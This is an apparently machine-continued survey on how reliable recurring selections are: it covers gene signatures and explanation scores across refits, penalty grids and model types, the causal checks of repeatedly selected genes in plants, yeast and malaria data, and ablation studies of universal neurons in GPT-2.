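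Ein-Dor, Kela and colleagues (2005), in *Outcome signature genes in breast cancer*, repeatedly applied van 't Veer's method to van 't Veer's own data, varying the choice of patients but not the laboratory methods or statistics. They drew 77 of 96 patients at random, ranked 5,852 genes by their correlation with the outcome, and kept the top 70. Two such lists shared 33.7 genes on average, even though the two groups always had at least 58 patients in common. When they used bootstrap samples to imitate separate groups of patients, the overlap fell to 12.2 genes. Random lists would share about 0.8. Drawing a different set of similar patients was therefore enough to change most of the list.

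The figure of 12.2 is only a rough guide to the result with new patients. A bootstrap sample of 77 contains only about 53 different people, which lowers the overlap, but two samples also share about 30 people, which raises it.

The lists were unstable because so many genes were about equally informative. Ein-Dor and colleagues found 1,234 genes correlated with the outcome and expected about 10% of them to be false findings. The strongest correlations were between 0.3 and 0.5, and a gene's correlation typically varied by about 0.1 from one group of 77 patients to the next, enough to move the gene hundreds of places in the ranking. With van 't Veer's training patients, seven sets of 70 lower-ranked genes predicted the outcome as well as the top 70, including one made up of the genes ranked 701 to 770.

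Gene lists were unstable for other cancers as well as breast cancer. Michiels, Koscielny and Hill (2005), in *Prediction of cancer outcome with microarrays*, reanalysed the seven largest studies that predicted cancer outcomes from gene activity, using many random training sets for each, and found that the gene lists varied widely between training sets. In a commentary on their work, *Microarrays and molecular research*, Ioannidis (2005) noted that five of the seven studies predicted no better than chance. The lists could therefore be unstable either because many genes carried the same information or because none carried usable information.

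More patients would make the lists more repeatable. Ein-Dor, Zuk and Domany calculated in *Thousands of samples are needed to generate a robust gene list* (2006) that two breast-cancer lists would typically share half their genes only if each study had several thousand patients. But a repeatable list could still leave out the genes that drive the disease. Ein-Dor and colleagues suggested in their 2005 paper that a "master gene" might control the spread of cancer in only one subgroup of patients. Its correlation with the outcome would then be modest in a mixed group, however large the group was.

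A gene list's link with survival is also weak evidence that the list is special. *Most Random Gene Expression Signatures Are Significantly Associated with Breast Cancer Outcome* (2011) compared 47 published lists with 1,000 random gene sets of the same size. Of the 47 lists, 42 were associated with survival, but only 18 had a stronger association than 95% of the random sets, and 11 had a weaker association than the typical random set.

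Some researchers argued that lists with different genes could still describe the same biology. *Pathway analysis reveals functional convergence of gene expression profiles in breast cancer* compared the 70-gene list with a list derived from wound healing. The lists shared only two genes, but 142 groups of genes that earlier studies had linked to cancer were over-represented in both. This supports the idea that the lists reflect shared processes, but it does not identify which genes in those processes matter.

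Ein-Dor and colleagues recommended repeating an analysis under every arbitrary choice, such as which patients to train on, to check whether its conclusions held. From about 2008, other researchers turned this check into a way to produce a single gene list, using methods like the counting and averaging described earlier.

### Ten thousand models of the same tumours

*Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels*, by Chama Bensmail, examines what such a combined list contains. The data come from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public collection, and cover 9,186 tumour samples and 727 samples of normal tissue taken next to tumours. Bensmail kept the 1,000 genes whose activity varied most and trained logistic regressions to recognise tumours. Each model adds up the gene activities with weights $\beta_j$, which it chooses to minimise

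$$\frac12\sum_j\beta_j^2+C\sum_i \ell_i(\beta)$$

where $\ell_i$ measures how badly the model predicts sample $i$. The first term is a penalty that shrinks the weights but, unlike lasso's, leaves all 1,000 genes in the model. A small $C$ means strong regularisation, because the penalty then counts for more.

Bensmail split the data into training and test sets in 100 ways and fitted a model for each of 100 values of $C$, from 0.001 to 1,000, on each split, for a total of 10,000 models. Within a split, all models had the same patients, and each value of $C$ has exactly one best solution, so any difference between the models came from $C$. To explain each model, Bensmail averaged its SHAP or LIME scores over 200 test patients who were hard to classify.

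The average accuracy was 98.4%. Strongly regularised models, roughly those with $C$ below 0.08, were 0.21 percentage points more accurate than weakly regularised ones. Bensmail treats the two groups as equally accurate because the gap is well within one percentage point, a tolerance used in earlier research. But the weakly regularised models made about 14% more errors, and the strongly regularised models did better in 96 of the 100 splits, so accuracy does give some reason to prefer strong regularisation.

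The lists from the two ends of the regularisation range shared about 34 of their 50 genes. Several other genes reached the top 50 often at one end and rarely or never at the other. HMGCS2 did so in 73 splits under strong regularisation and in none under weak regularisation, while CCK did so in 2 splits under strong regularisation and 87 under weak.

The mathematics suggests a partial explanation. As $C$ approaches zero, the weights approach

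$$\beta_j\approx C\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)\,x_{ij}$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for a tumour and 0 for normal tissue, $\bar y$ is the average of $y_i$, and $x_{ij}$ is the activity of gene $j$ in sample $i$. Each weight then depends only on that gene's own association with tumours. With a weaker penalty, the weights also take into account what the other genes already explain. The two ends of the range therefore lean towards marginal and conditional importance, which can rank the same genes differently.

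This account holds only if the genes carry overlapping information, and one of Bensmail's tests is consistent with it. When Bensmail replaced the genes with 50 or 100 uncorrelated combinations of them, the explanations became nearly identical across the whole range. But the replacement also discarded much of the data, so Bensmail does not consider the result proof that correlation caused the disagreement.

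### The grid decides what the average contains

Analysts usually try a list of penalty values, called a grid. Bensmail simulated 50 analysts who each drew ten data splits and used ten values of $C$ between 0.01 and 10. Each analyst scaled the 100 resulting explanations to the same length, averaged them keeping their signs, and reported the 50 genes with the largest averages.

HMGCS2 appeared in none of the 50 reports. Its median rank was 44 in the average explanation of the strongly regularised models but 113 in the analysts' averages, because only three of their ten values of $C$ gave strongly regularised models. When the grid was centred on 0.01 instead of 0.316, HMGCS2 appeared in more than 80% of the reports. It disappeared again when the grid was centred on 10, although the models on the 0.01 and 10 grids differed in accuracy by only 0.06 percentage points.

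Bensmail repeated the simulation with seven grid centres. For five of them, the table shows results for eleven genes that LIME reliably ranked in the top 50 only under the strongest regularisation ($C$ up to 0.016) and four that it reliably ranked there only under weak regularisation ($C$ above 0.081).

| Centre of the grid | $C$ of the most similar model | Strong-regularisation genes reported | Weak-regularisation genes reported |
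|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0015 | 86% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 0.0071 | 43% | 59% |
| 0.316 | 0.0215 | 27% | 87% |
| 1 | 0.033 | 19% | 100% |
| 10 | 3.3 | 16% | 100% |

Across all 350 simulated analysts, the Spearman rank correlation between the centre of the grid and the $C$ of the most similar model was 0.92. Part of this correlation arises because the most similar model has to be on the grid. On a logarithmic scale, Bensmail measured a correlation of 0.88, but picking a grid point at random would give about 0.7. The changes in the reported genes are stronger evidence that the grid matters.

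The choice of grid could also affect which genes a laboratory tests. Suppose a researcher sets aside the 25 genes shared by all the models and follows up the ten highest-ranked of the rest. The shortlists from the grids centred on 0.01 and 10 would share only 2.4 genes on average.

These results apply to averages of signed scores. Many studies average absolute values instead, but Bensmail did not test that rule on these models. The study also did not test lasso-type penalties, which drop genes from the model. Bensmail has filed patent applications for the analysis method.

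### How much of a panel one model contains

A reader may assume that some accurate model relies on all the genes in a reported panel. Bensmail checks this with *model-relative provenance*, the largest share of the panel found in any one model's own top genes:

$$\text{prov}(P)=\max_i\frac{|P\cap T_i|}{|P|}$$

Here $P$ is the reported panel and $T_i$ is the set of top genes in model $i$. With the conventional grid, the average was 0.82 under LIME, or 41 of 50 genes. In 43 of the 50 simulations, the panel covered the genes of both ends of the range more fully than any of the 100 models it was based on. The analysts had measured each model's accuracy, but never the accuracy of a model that used the panel's combination of genes.

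Low provenance is a problem only for some claims. An average over models can be a good estimate of average importance even if no single model resembles it, but presenting it as the reasoning of a validated model is misleading. High provenance does not make a panel correct either, since a panel copied from the top 50 genes of one poor model would score 1.

### Counting genes across a grid

Bensmail also tried selecting genes by how often they reached the top 50 across each analyst's 100 models, and compared the result with an averaged panel of the same length. Counting did better at a threshold of 0.3. Under LIME, it kept 46% of the eleven strong-regularisation genes, while averaging kept 36%. Under SHAP, it kept 76% of a similar set of seven genes, while averaging kept 69%. At a threshold of 0.7, both methods lost all eleven genes under LIME. Under SHAP, counting kept 11% and averaging kept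 6%, a difference of less than one gene.

Counting has this limitation because the frequency is a weighted average over the settings in the grid:

$$\hat\pi_j=\sum_g w_g\,\hat\pi_j(g)$$

where $w_g$ is the share of models fitted at setting $g$ and $\hat\pi_j(g)$ is the gene's selection frequency at that setting. Suppose a gene reaches the top 50 in 73% of strongly regularised models and in no others, much like HMGCS2. On the conventional grid, with three of ten settings on that side, its frequency is 0.3 × 0.73, or 0.22. To reach 0.7, the analyst would have to put 96% of the models there. A high threshold therefore favours genes that matter at most of the settings the analyst happened to try.

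Stability selection avoids this averaging by using a feature's highest frequency at any one penalty. The gene in this example would score 0.73 and pass if the range of penalties included strong regularisation.

### Genes that recur separately but not together

Each gene in a panel can be in most of the models even if no model contains the whole panel. Take ten models and four genes:

- Models 1 to 3 contain B, C and D but not A.
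- Models 4 to 6 contain A, C and D but not B.
- Models 7 to 9 contain A, B and D but not C.
- Model 10 contains A, B and C but not D.

Genes A, B and C each appear in seven of ten models and D appears in nine, so all four meet a recurrence threshold of 0.7, even though no model contains all four.

In general, if each of $k$ genes is in at least a share $\pi$ of the models, each is missing from at most $1-\pi$ of them. The share of models that contain all $k$ is therefore at least

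$$1-k(1-\pi)$$

For a threshold of 0.7, this is 40% for two genes and 10% for three. For four genes the formula gives a negative number, so it doesn't guarantee even one model. The guarantee reaches zero at ten genes for a threshold of 0.9 and at two genes for a threshold of 0.5.

In Bensmail's tumour data, the worst case did not occur at high thresholds. At a threshold of 0.7, at least one model contained all 24 genes in the panel. At 0.3, the closest model was missing about a fifth of the panel's 56 genes. An analyst cannot use the individual frequencies to tell these situations apart and has to check the models directly.

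### Pooling different kinds of models

Many studies keep only the genes that several algorithms agree on. To test this practice, Bensmail added 10,000 neural networks and 10,000 boosted-tree models to the 10,000 logistic regressions. Within each type, the new models had the same settings but different seeds and data splits. The table shows which genes reached the top 50 in at least 70% of models. It uses a stricter definition of the gene groups, based on the logistic regressions: 16 genes shared by strong and weak regularisation, 16 specific to strong and 2 specific to weak.

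| Models | Genes kept | Shared (of 16) | Strong regularisation (of 16) | Weak regularisation (of 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regressions | 23 | 16 | 5 | 2 |
| Neural networks | 20 | 11 | 3 | 1 |
| Boosted trees | 31 | 14 | 13 | 0 |
| All pooled | 19 | 13 | 6 | 0 |

Pooling gave the shortest list. Each kind of model contributes a third of the pooled frequency, so even a gene that appears in every boosted-tree model needs an average frequency of 0.55 in the other two kinds to reach 0.7. At a threshold of 0.9, only eight genes passed, all from the shared group.

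The boosted trees recovered most of the genes specific to strong regularisation, so these genes are not just a side effect of one penalty. However, both kinds of models learned from the same samples.

A count based only on the size of the scores would also miss a disagreement among the neural networks. In 79 of the 100 splits, SHAP separated out about 3% of the networks, whose scores pointed in roughly the opposite direction from the rest. The two groups had almost the same accuracy. The reversal may not have affected the predictions, because they depended only on the difference between each network's two outputs, and SHAP explained just one of those outputs.

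### A radiation-resistance study refitted 20 times

Bensmail also reconstructed a study by Lewis and Kemp (2021), who had trained a model to predict which tumours would resist radiation. The reconstruction covered the same 915 tumours and 22,835 genes. Bensmail refitted the model on 20 random divisions of the patients, averaged the absolute SHAP scores, and kept the top 50 genes. This panel is not the list that Lewis and Kemp published.

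No gene in the panel was in the top 50 of all 20 refits. On average, a panel gene made the top 50 in 7.4 refits, and the refit closest to the panel contained only 23 of the panel's 50 genes. Selecting genes by frequency did not produce a useful list either. A threshold of 0.7 left four genes, and 0.9 usually left none.

Any two refits shared about nine of their top 50 genes. Chance would give about 0.1, so the models found some of the same signal. They also predicted fairly well, with an average AUC of 0.81, compared with 0.85 in the original study. As in the early breast-cancer data, models that predicted about equally well relied on largely different genes.

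Each refit had its own test patients, so Bensmail checked whether differences between the patients caused the disagreement. Overlap was the number of genes in both lists divided by the number in either. It was 0.89 when the lists came from one model applied to two separate groups of 40 patients, and 0.11 when they came from two models applied to the same 40 patients, so the disagreement came from the models. A second version of the data, which another group had processed independently, gave nearly the same results.

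Longer lists seemed to agree much better. With 500 genes from each refit, the overlap rose to 0.58, and the same biological term was over-represented in all 20 lists. Bensmail attributes the better agreement to the length of the lists, but two random lists of 500 genes would share only about 11, while these shared about 366. A more likely reason is that each model used far fewer than 500 genes. If the software filled the remaining places with zero-score genes in a fixed order, every list would contain the same filler. Another of Bensmail's analyses of the refits covers only 1,216 genes in total, which fits this explanation. Agreement about pathways can therefore be an artefact, and analysts should remove zero-score genes before testing for it.

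At 50 genes per list, where filler is less likely, 10 of the 20 refits had no over-represented pathway, and no pathway appeared in more than two refits. Unlike the breast-cancer lists, these refits did not converge on common processes.

### Disagreement between model classes outside genetics

The same problem appears in data on loans, criminal justice and medicine. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana B, 2026) compared four tree-based models with logistic regression on 24 public datasets, using three seeds and default settings. It considered only cases that all five models put in the same class, about 68% of the test data. For each case, it calculated the rank correlation between the SHAP scores of each pair of models, making 93,510 comparisons in total.

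The average correlation was 0.676 between two tree-based models and 0.415 between a tree-based model and logistic regression. The correlation was below 0.5 in 35.4% of all comparisons. In 76.8% of the pairs, the two models differed in at least one of their top three features, which are the ones people would notice most. In COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending, one tree-based model gave the most weight to prior convictions and logistic regression gave the most to age, for defendants whom both classified as high risk.

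Part of the gap comes from what the models can represent. In a linear model, a feature's SHAP score is its weight times its distance from the average, whatever the values of the other features. A tree-based model can learn that prior convictions matter more for young defendants, so its score for convictions can also depend on age.

Thackshanaramana B concludes that the class of model, not random variation in training, causes the disagreement. The main evidence is an experiment in which two boosted-tree models with different seeds had a correlation of exactly 1, compared with 0.369 between boosted trees and logistic regression. But as Bensmail points out, boosted trees use no randomness unless the analyst turns on random sampling of rows or columns. With default settings, the experiment probably compared two identical models.

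A further comparison included neural networks, which do vary with the seed:

| Pair of models | Average rank correlation | Share below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear and linear | 0.827 | 6.7% |
| Tree and tree | 0.717 | 10.0% |
| Neural and neural | 0.552 | 34.4% |
| Linear and tree | 0.525 | 40.1% |
| Linear and neural | 0.509 | 46.9% |
| Neural and tree | 0.509 | 48.8% |

Two neural networks disagreed with each other almost as much as a linear model did with a tree-based one. The class of model clearly matters, but it is not the only cause of disagreement.

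Other differences between the models may also contribute. Logistic regression was less accurate, at 79.2% compared with about 82% for the others, so it may have missed some real patterns. The models also had to agree only on the predicted class, so one could predict it with near certainty and another only narrowly. The gap between tree–tree and tree–linear agreement also varied with the explanation method. It was only 0.078 with LIME, on five of the datasets, compared with 0.261 with SHAP in the main study.

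Thackshanaramana B also tested whether agreement among some models predicts agreement with another. When four models had an average correlation above 0.7 for a case, a fifth model agreed with them 89.2% of the time. When the average was below 0.5, it agreed 34.1% of the time. Recurrence therefore helps predict whether the next model trained on the same data will give a similar explanation, but not whether that explanation is right.

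### What other studies say about the disputed genes

Because the correct answer for the tumour data is unknown, Bensmail looked for outside evidence on the genes that changed places. For six of them, studies that measured proteins in tumours and normal tissue consistently found that the protein differed in the same direction as the gene's activity in the tumour data. Five of the six, including HMGCS2, belonged to the strongly regularised models, and one belonged to the weakly regularised models.

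Bensmail also compared tumours with normal tissue separately at 30 collection sites, which mostly differ in the type of cancer they cover. HMGCS2 was clearly less active in tumours at 24 sites and more active at two. Ten of the twelve genes most typical of strong regularisation differed in the same direction at most sites, compared with five of the twelve most typical of weak regularisation. Some of the weak-regularisation genes seem to distinguish one tissue from another more than they distinguish tumours from normal tissue.

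HMGCS2 therefore looks like a real marker of tumours, although it was missing from all 50 reports based on the conventional grid. Its low activity may or may not help tumours grow. Camarero and colleagues, whom Bensmail cites, identified the gene in 2006 as a target of c-Myc, a protein that is overactive in many cancers, so the low activity could simply be a consequence of c-Myc. To find out, a researcher would have to change the activity of HMGCS2 in living cells and measure whether they grow differently.

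## Frequent selection checked against experiments in the world

A few teams have ranked genes by how often they recur across refits and then checked the ranking against experiments that deleted the genes. Most counted how often a gene had a large estimated causal effect, and included lasso and similar methods only for comparison. A success could therefore come from the causal method, the repetition, or both.

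### Causal stability ranking

In *Causal stability ranking*, Stekhoven, Moraes and colleagues (2012) wanted to use only data from undisturbed organisms to choose which genes to delete. Their method, CStaR, runs an earlier method, IDA, on many subsamples.

IDA starts with the PC algorithm, which connects two variables unless it finds other variables that account for the relationship between them. The algorithm can sometimes also infer the direction of a connection. For example, if two genes are unrelated in general but related among plants that flower at the same time, both genes probably influence flowering time.

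Several causal diagrams usually fit the data equally well. IDA calculates the effect $\theta_{j,r}$ of gene $j$ in each diagram $r$ and keeps the smallest absolute value:

$$\beta_j=\min_r|\theta_{j,r}|$$

If a gene has an effect of 0.6 in one diagram and none in another, the result is 0. A value above 0 means the gene has an effect in every diagram that fits.

CStaR runs IDA on 100 random half-samples and records how often each gene is among the top $q$. It does this for a range of values of $q$ and orders the genes by their median rank.

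IDA assumes that causes never form a loop and that no unmeasured variable influences two of the measured ones. The second assumption is doubtful for the plant data, which came from 47 samples of natural varieties of *Arabidopsis thaliana*. Related varieties might share both late flowering and high activity of a gene that doesn't affect flowering, and IDA could then wrongly identify that gene as a cause in most half-samples. Stekhoven and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can check the assumptions and that CStaR cannot confirm a cause.

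CStaR also uses Meinshausen and Bühlmann's limit on false selections, but it defines a false selection as a gene whose true lower bound is zero. For the top-ranked gene, the limit was 0.32% of all 21,326 genes, or about 68 genes. The published list had only 25 genes, so all of them could be false selections without exceeding the limit.

### Deleting the top-ranked genes in plants

Five of the 25 genes were already known to affect flowering time. Three of these five were in a database of 119 known regulators, compared with about 0.14 expected by chance.

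The team could easily obtain mutant seeds for 13 of the other 20 genes, and nine of these mutants produced enough plants to test. The team compared each mutant with ordinary plants on up to three measures: the time until the flower stem appeared under short days, the time until it appeared under long days, and the number of leaves when it appeared. Four of the nine differed from ordinary plants at the 5% significance level on at least one measure.

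The team ran 21 tests on the nine mutants and did not correct for multiple testing. If no gene had an effect and the tests were independent, about one mutant would pass by chance, and four or more would pass about 1% of the time. The smallest p-value was 0.02, so no gene's result would remain significant after a standard correction. The results are fairly good evidence that the list contains some causes, but weak evidence for any particular gene. Even so, *Estimating causal effects with a non-paranormal method* later counted all four genes that passed among nine "known regulators" when testing another algorithm on the same data.

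The paper reports no comparison with mutants of genes chosen at random or by lasso, so the success rate of four in nine has no baseline. A failed test does not rule out a gene, because plants often have a second gene that can do the same job.

### A first comparison on yeast

The team compared methods in yeast. They had measurements of 5,361 genes in 63 samples from undisturbed cells, and measurements from 234 experiments, most of which deleted a single gene. They counted the largest 5% of the measured effects as true. CStaR found these effects more reliably than a single run of IDA, and IDA found them more reliably than lasso, elastic net (a relative of lasso) or simple correlation.

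Both the causal method and the repetition therefore seemed to help. But the team fitted lasso and elastic net only once, so it is unclear from this comparison whether repeating them would have closed the gap.

Repetition may help methods like IDA partly by averaging out the effect of an arbitrary choice, the order in which the genes are listed. Maathuis reports in *Learning gene regulatory networks* that this order strongly affected the output of such methods on yeast data. Removing this dependence and also shuffling the order in each subsample worked best.

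### Why different environments carry causal information

*Invariant causal prediction*, or ICP, uses data from several *environments*, such as undisturbed cells and cells with deleted genes. It looks for features whose relationship with the outcome stays the same in all of them. Meinshausen, Hauser and colleagues (2016), in *Methods for causal inference from gene perturbation experiments and validation*, explain the idea with a cause $X_2$ and a consequence $X_1$ of an outcome $Y$:

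$$Y=X_2+\varepsilon_Y,\qquad X_1=2Y+\sigma\varepsilon_1,\qquad X_2=\sigma\varepsilon_2$$

The three error terms are independent with variance 1. $\sigma$ is 1 in the first environment and 2 in the second. The table shows the best linear prediction of $Y$ in each.

| Features used | Coefficients, first environment | Coefficients, second environment | Unexplained variance, first | Unexplained variance, second |
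|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 2 | 5 |
| $X_1$ (consequence) | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.83 |
| $X_2$ (cause) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $X_1$ and $X_2$ | 0.40 and 0.20 | 0.25 and 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

In both environments, the consequence alone predicts better than the cause alone, so a procedure that kept one feature would choose the consequence in nearly every resample, as with the blood marker described earlier. But only the model that uses the cause alone has the same coefficient and the same unexplained variance in both environments.

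ICP tests every set of features in this way and keeps the features shared by every set it does not reject. At a 95% confidence level, in at least 95% of datasets, all the features it returns are direct causes. The guarantee requires that the interventions do not act directly on the outcome. *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (2015) also assumes that the relationships are linear and that no hidden variable strongly affects both genes in a pair.

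With only one environment, nothing can vary between environments, so every set of features passes, including the empty set. The sets then have no feature in common, so ICP returns none. Resampling one dataset does not help, because the resamples all come from the same environment and differ only by chance.

A Bayesian version of the method makes this explicit. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data*, calculate the probability that a set $S$ is the invariant one:

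$$p(S\mid\text{data})\propto p(S)\prod_{e}\prod_{i}\frac{g(y_{ei}\mid x^{S}_{ei})}{p_e(y_{ei}\mid x^{S}_{ei})}$$

Here $p(S)$ is the probability before seeing the data, $g$ predicts the outcome from the features in $S$ using all environments together, and $p_e$ does so using only environment $e$. With a single environment, $g$ and $p_e$ are identical, so every ratio is 1 and the data do not change the probabilities. With several environments, the method gives each feature a probability without repeated refitting.

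### Predicting the effects of yeast deletions

Meinshausen and colleagues tested ICP on yeast data with 6,170 genes, 160 undisturbed samples and 1,479 samples that each had one gene deleted. They treated the undisturbed samples as one environment and all the deletions as another. For each gene, they looked for other genes that influence its activity, without using the deletions whose effects they wanted to predict. They repeated this on random samples of the data and ranked the pairs of genes by how often they were selected.

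A prediction counted as correct if the deletion pushed the activity of both genes outside the range seen in all other samples. Only about 0.1% of the 9.1 million testable pairs met this standard. The team chose a strict definition because results of an earlier yeast test had depended heavily on what counted as success. Stekhoven and colleagues had followed that test's approach.

The four most frequently selected pairs were all correct, as were three of the next 16. Random guessing would give at most 0.03 correct pairs in 20. Within ICP, pairs selected more often were therefore more likely to be correct. *Causal Dantzig* (2017) presents a related method that allows for hidden variables, and reports that the four pairs this method selected most often were also correct. ICP can also do well without a frequency ranking. *Invariance, Causality and Robustness* (2018) reports that six of the eight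 pairs ICP found statistically significant in these data were correct.

In this test, Meinshausen and colleagues ranked the predictions of both ICP and lasso by selection frequency, and lasso did worse. Since both methods used repetition, repetition cannot explain the gap.

### A problem with the yeast test

Long and Ha (2021), in *Sample Selection Bias in Evaluation of Prediction Performance of Causal Models*, found another possible explanation. The laboratory that produced the data had mostly deleted genes that it already suspected of regulating others. If two genes are strongly correlated, a method can predict that each affects the other. The experiments are more likely to have tested the correct prediction, and if they didn't test the wrong one, it doesn't count against the method.

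Long and Ha repeated the analysis with a looser definition of success, which about 6% of tested pairs met. Eight of ICP's top ten testable predictions were correct. For six of the ten pairs, ICP also ranked the reverse direction among its top 60 predictions out of tens of millions. But the laboratory had deleted the second gene in only one of the ten pairs, and in that case the reverse prediction was wrong.

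They then scored only the roughly 2.2 million pairs in which the laboratory had deleted both genes. All the methods did much worse, and ICP did worst. The causal Dantzig beat lasso by only three correct predictions. This removes most of the evidence that causal methods predict such effects better than lasso. The earlier successes are still valid, because those deletions did change the other gene's activity.

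Yeast gene names encode positions on the chromosome, and in seven of the eight correct pairs the two genes are next to each other or nearly so, such as YLL019C and YLL020C. Deleting a stretch of DNA can directly disturb the gene beside it, so some of the successes may reflect this damage rather than regulation.

Long and Ha also simulated experiments of similar size, with linear effects and no hidden variables. In one set, the outcome had one direct cause and one direct consequence, and each method named its most likely cause:

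| Method | Correct when the cause was strong | Correct when the consequence was much more strongly correlated |
|---|---|---|
| Lasso | 100% | 0% |
| Causal Dantzig | 70–85% | 35–46% |
| ICP | 27–34% | 19–34% |
| Lasso with its coefficients shuffled | 25–32% | 19–34% |

Lasso failed every time the consequence dominated, as theory predicts. The causal Dantzig did better in those cases but was still wrong more than half the time. ICP usually found too little evidence to identify any cause. When that happened, Long and Ha used the shuffled lasso coefficients as its result, so its scores are close to those in the last row.

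### Separating the causal method from the repetition

To measure the two contributions separately, a study would need to run lasso and a causal method both once and repeatedly on the same data. None of the yeast comparisons did all four:

| Yeast comparison | Lasso, one fit | Lasso, repeated | Causal method, one fit | Causal method, repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stekhoven and colleagues | Worse than IDA | Not tested | IDA better than lasso | CStaR best |
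| Meinshausen and colleagues | Not tested | Worse than ICP | Not tested | ICP best |
| Long and Ha, both genes deleted | Not tested | Better than ICP | Not tested | ICP worst, causal Dantzig slightly ahead of lasso |

The first row is evidence that repetition helps, but only for IDA and in one dataset. The evidence for the causal methods is mixed, since their clearest advantage over repeated lasso disappeared under Long and Ha's scoring. In principle, repetition can reduce the noise in a causal estimate, but any causal information has to come from the method's assumptions or from differences between environments.

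### Larger experiments on human cells

Newer experiments use CRISPR, a gene-editing technique, to suppress hundreds of genes one at a time and measure the response of individual cells. *CausalBench* (Chevalley, Roohani and colleagues, 2022) uses more than 200,000 such cells from two human cell lines to compare methods that infer which genes regulate which. Methods that learned from the interventions did no better than methods that used only undisturbed cells, and causal methods did no better than non-causal ones. Chevalley and colleagues attribute this partly to methods performing poorly with so many genes.

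Sprengel and Velten (2026), in *Comparison of interventional causal structure learning algorithms for gene regulatory network inference*, found a similar gap between simulations and real data. In simulations with ten genes, two causal methods scored 0.92 and 0.90 out of 1 for recovering the true network. A non-causal method scored 0.53, partly because it often reversed cause and effect. Performance was unreliable on real melanoma cells, which they attribute to noise and the difficulty of handling many genes. They also had no trustworthy reference network for the real cells.

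These benchmarks test causal methods, but they do not test whether recurring results are more accurate. *Proxy-Adjusted Causal Discovery from Targeted Interventions* (2026) comes closer to testing this. It fitted two methods, ARGEN and PABM, to five overlapping parts of a dataset of leukaemia cells. ARGEN's networks were more repeatable, with an average overlap of 0.636 compared with 0.588 for PABM, but the links PABM selected were more strongly associated with the interventions in held-out cells. The difference in repeatability is small and comes from one dataset.

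*Large-Scale Bayesian Causal Discovery with Interventional Data* (2025) compares its results across subsamples and across two separate CRISPR experiments. The comparison across experiments is a harder test because unmeasured conditions differ between them.

### Malaria mapping without an intervention

Researchers often cannot intervene. Arambepola, Gething and Cameron (2020), in *Nonparametric Causal Feature Selection for Spatiotemporal Risk Mapping of Malaria Incidence*, looked for environmental causes of malaria in Madagascar, using monthly cases from 2,801 health facilities. Their 40 features included elevation, and rainfall and temperature at delays of zero to three months. They ran the PC algorithm on many subsamples and ranked each feature by how often it came out as a direct cause. They describe these shares as a relative ranking, not as the probability that each feature is a cause.

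They repeated the procedure on 13 overlapping one-year periods. The causal method's rankings had an average correlation of 0.87 across periods, compared with 0.13 and 0.21 for two versions of a standard Bayesian selection method. Neighbouring periods shared 11 of their 12 months, which made agreement easier for all the methods. Only the causal method used subsampling, so this comparison also doesn't separate the effect of subsampling from that of the method itself. Arambepola and colleagues think that both the subsampling and the flexible independence tests made the rankings stable.

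In the more flexible of two prediction models, the causally selected features usually forecast malaria better than the features from the Bayesian method. But better forecasts do not show that the features are causes. In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt compared models on 16 tasks in areas such as health and employment. In every task, a model with all the features predicted better in new settings than one restricted to likely causes. Adding consequences of the outcome to the likely causes also improved predictions in new settings.

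The malaria ranking looked plausible, with elevation, dryness and night-time temperature near the top. Arambepola and colleagues caution against treating that plausibility as validation of the method. The yeast data support their caution. Among ICP's 20 most frequently selected pairs, Meinshausen and colleagues found seven confirmed by the deletions and four with a recorded interaction in a biological database. Only one pair was in both groups.

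## Whether neurons and learned features that recur across training runs matter more

Researchers can test directly whether the parts of a neural network that recur across training runs have larger causal effects than the rest. In a procedure called ablation, they remove a part in software, run the network again on the same text or images, and measure how much the output changes. Testing a frequently selected gene is harder, because biologists have to delete it from living cells or plants. However, ablation measures a part's effect on the network's output, not on the world the network makes predictions about.

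Researchers study two kinds of recurrence inside networks. Some retrain the whole network from new seeds and look for neurons that behave alike in all the resulting networks, which tests whether different networks learn the same parts. Others keep one network fixed and retrain only the sparse autoencoder (SAE) they use to read it, which tests whether they get the same description of that network each time. An SAE is a small network that rewrites another network's activations, the numbers that network computes at some layer, as a sum of a few learned directions. Training a different SAE does not change the network's outputs, so a learned direction that fails to recur across SAE seeds may still describe something the network uses.

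### Neurons shared by independently trained networks

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared five GPT-2 language models trained from different seeds. They recorded every neuron's activity over 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words) and looked for neurons in different models that were active on the same inputs. Only 1–5% of neurons were "universal" in this sense, and most of these had a clear interpretation.

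Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, then used ablation to test whether universal neurons matter more. They studied five GPT-2 Small networks at three points in training and matched neurons by their activity over 5 million tokens. For neuron $k$ in one network, they calculated the excess correlation with a second network:

$$\varrho_k=\max_{\ell}\rho_{k,\ell}-\max_{\ell}\bar\rho_{k,\ell}$$

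Here $\rho_{k,\ell}$ is the correlation between the activities of neuron $k$ and neuron $\ell$ in the second network. $\bar\rho_{k,\ell}$ is the same correlation after a random matrix has mixed the second network's neurons within each layer. The mixed neurons carry much the same information as the originals, but none of them is a single unit that the network learned. Subtracting the best correlation with a mixed neuron removes the part of a match that any combination of neurons could provide. If a neuron's highest correlation is 0.8 with an original neuron and 0.2 with a mixed one, the excess is 0.6.

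Nandan and colleagues called a neuron universal if its excess correlation was above 0.5. By the last checkpoint, 5.7% of neurons met this standard, compared with 11.3% at a threshold of 0.4 and 2.4% at 0.6. They compared a reference network with each of the other four separately, so a neuron could count as universal with a match in only one of them. More than 80% of universal neurons were still universal at the next checkpoint.

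For the ablation, the team set the neurons' outputs to zero and measured two changes. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the token that actually comes next. The KL divergence measures how much the probabilities of all possible next tokens shift:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

where $P$ is the network's prediction before the ablation and $Q$ the prediction after it. If the network gave two tokens a probability of 50% each and now gives them 90% and 10%, the divergence is 0.51. If nothing changes, it is 0.

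Ablating the universal neurons raised both measures substantially, while ablating non-universal neurons changed them very little. This held at all three checkpoints and all three thresholds. The difference was by far the largest in the first layer, but universal neurons also had larger effects than non-universal neurons within each layer, so their position in the network does not explain the whole difference.

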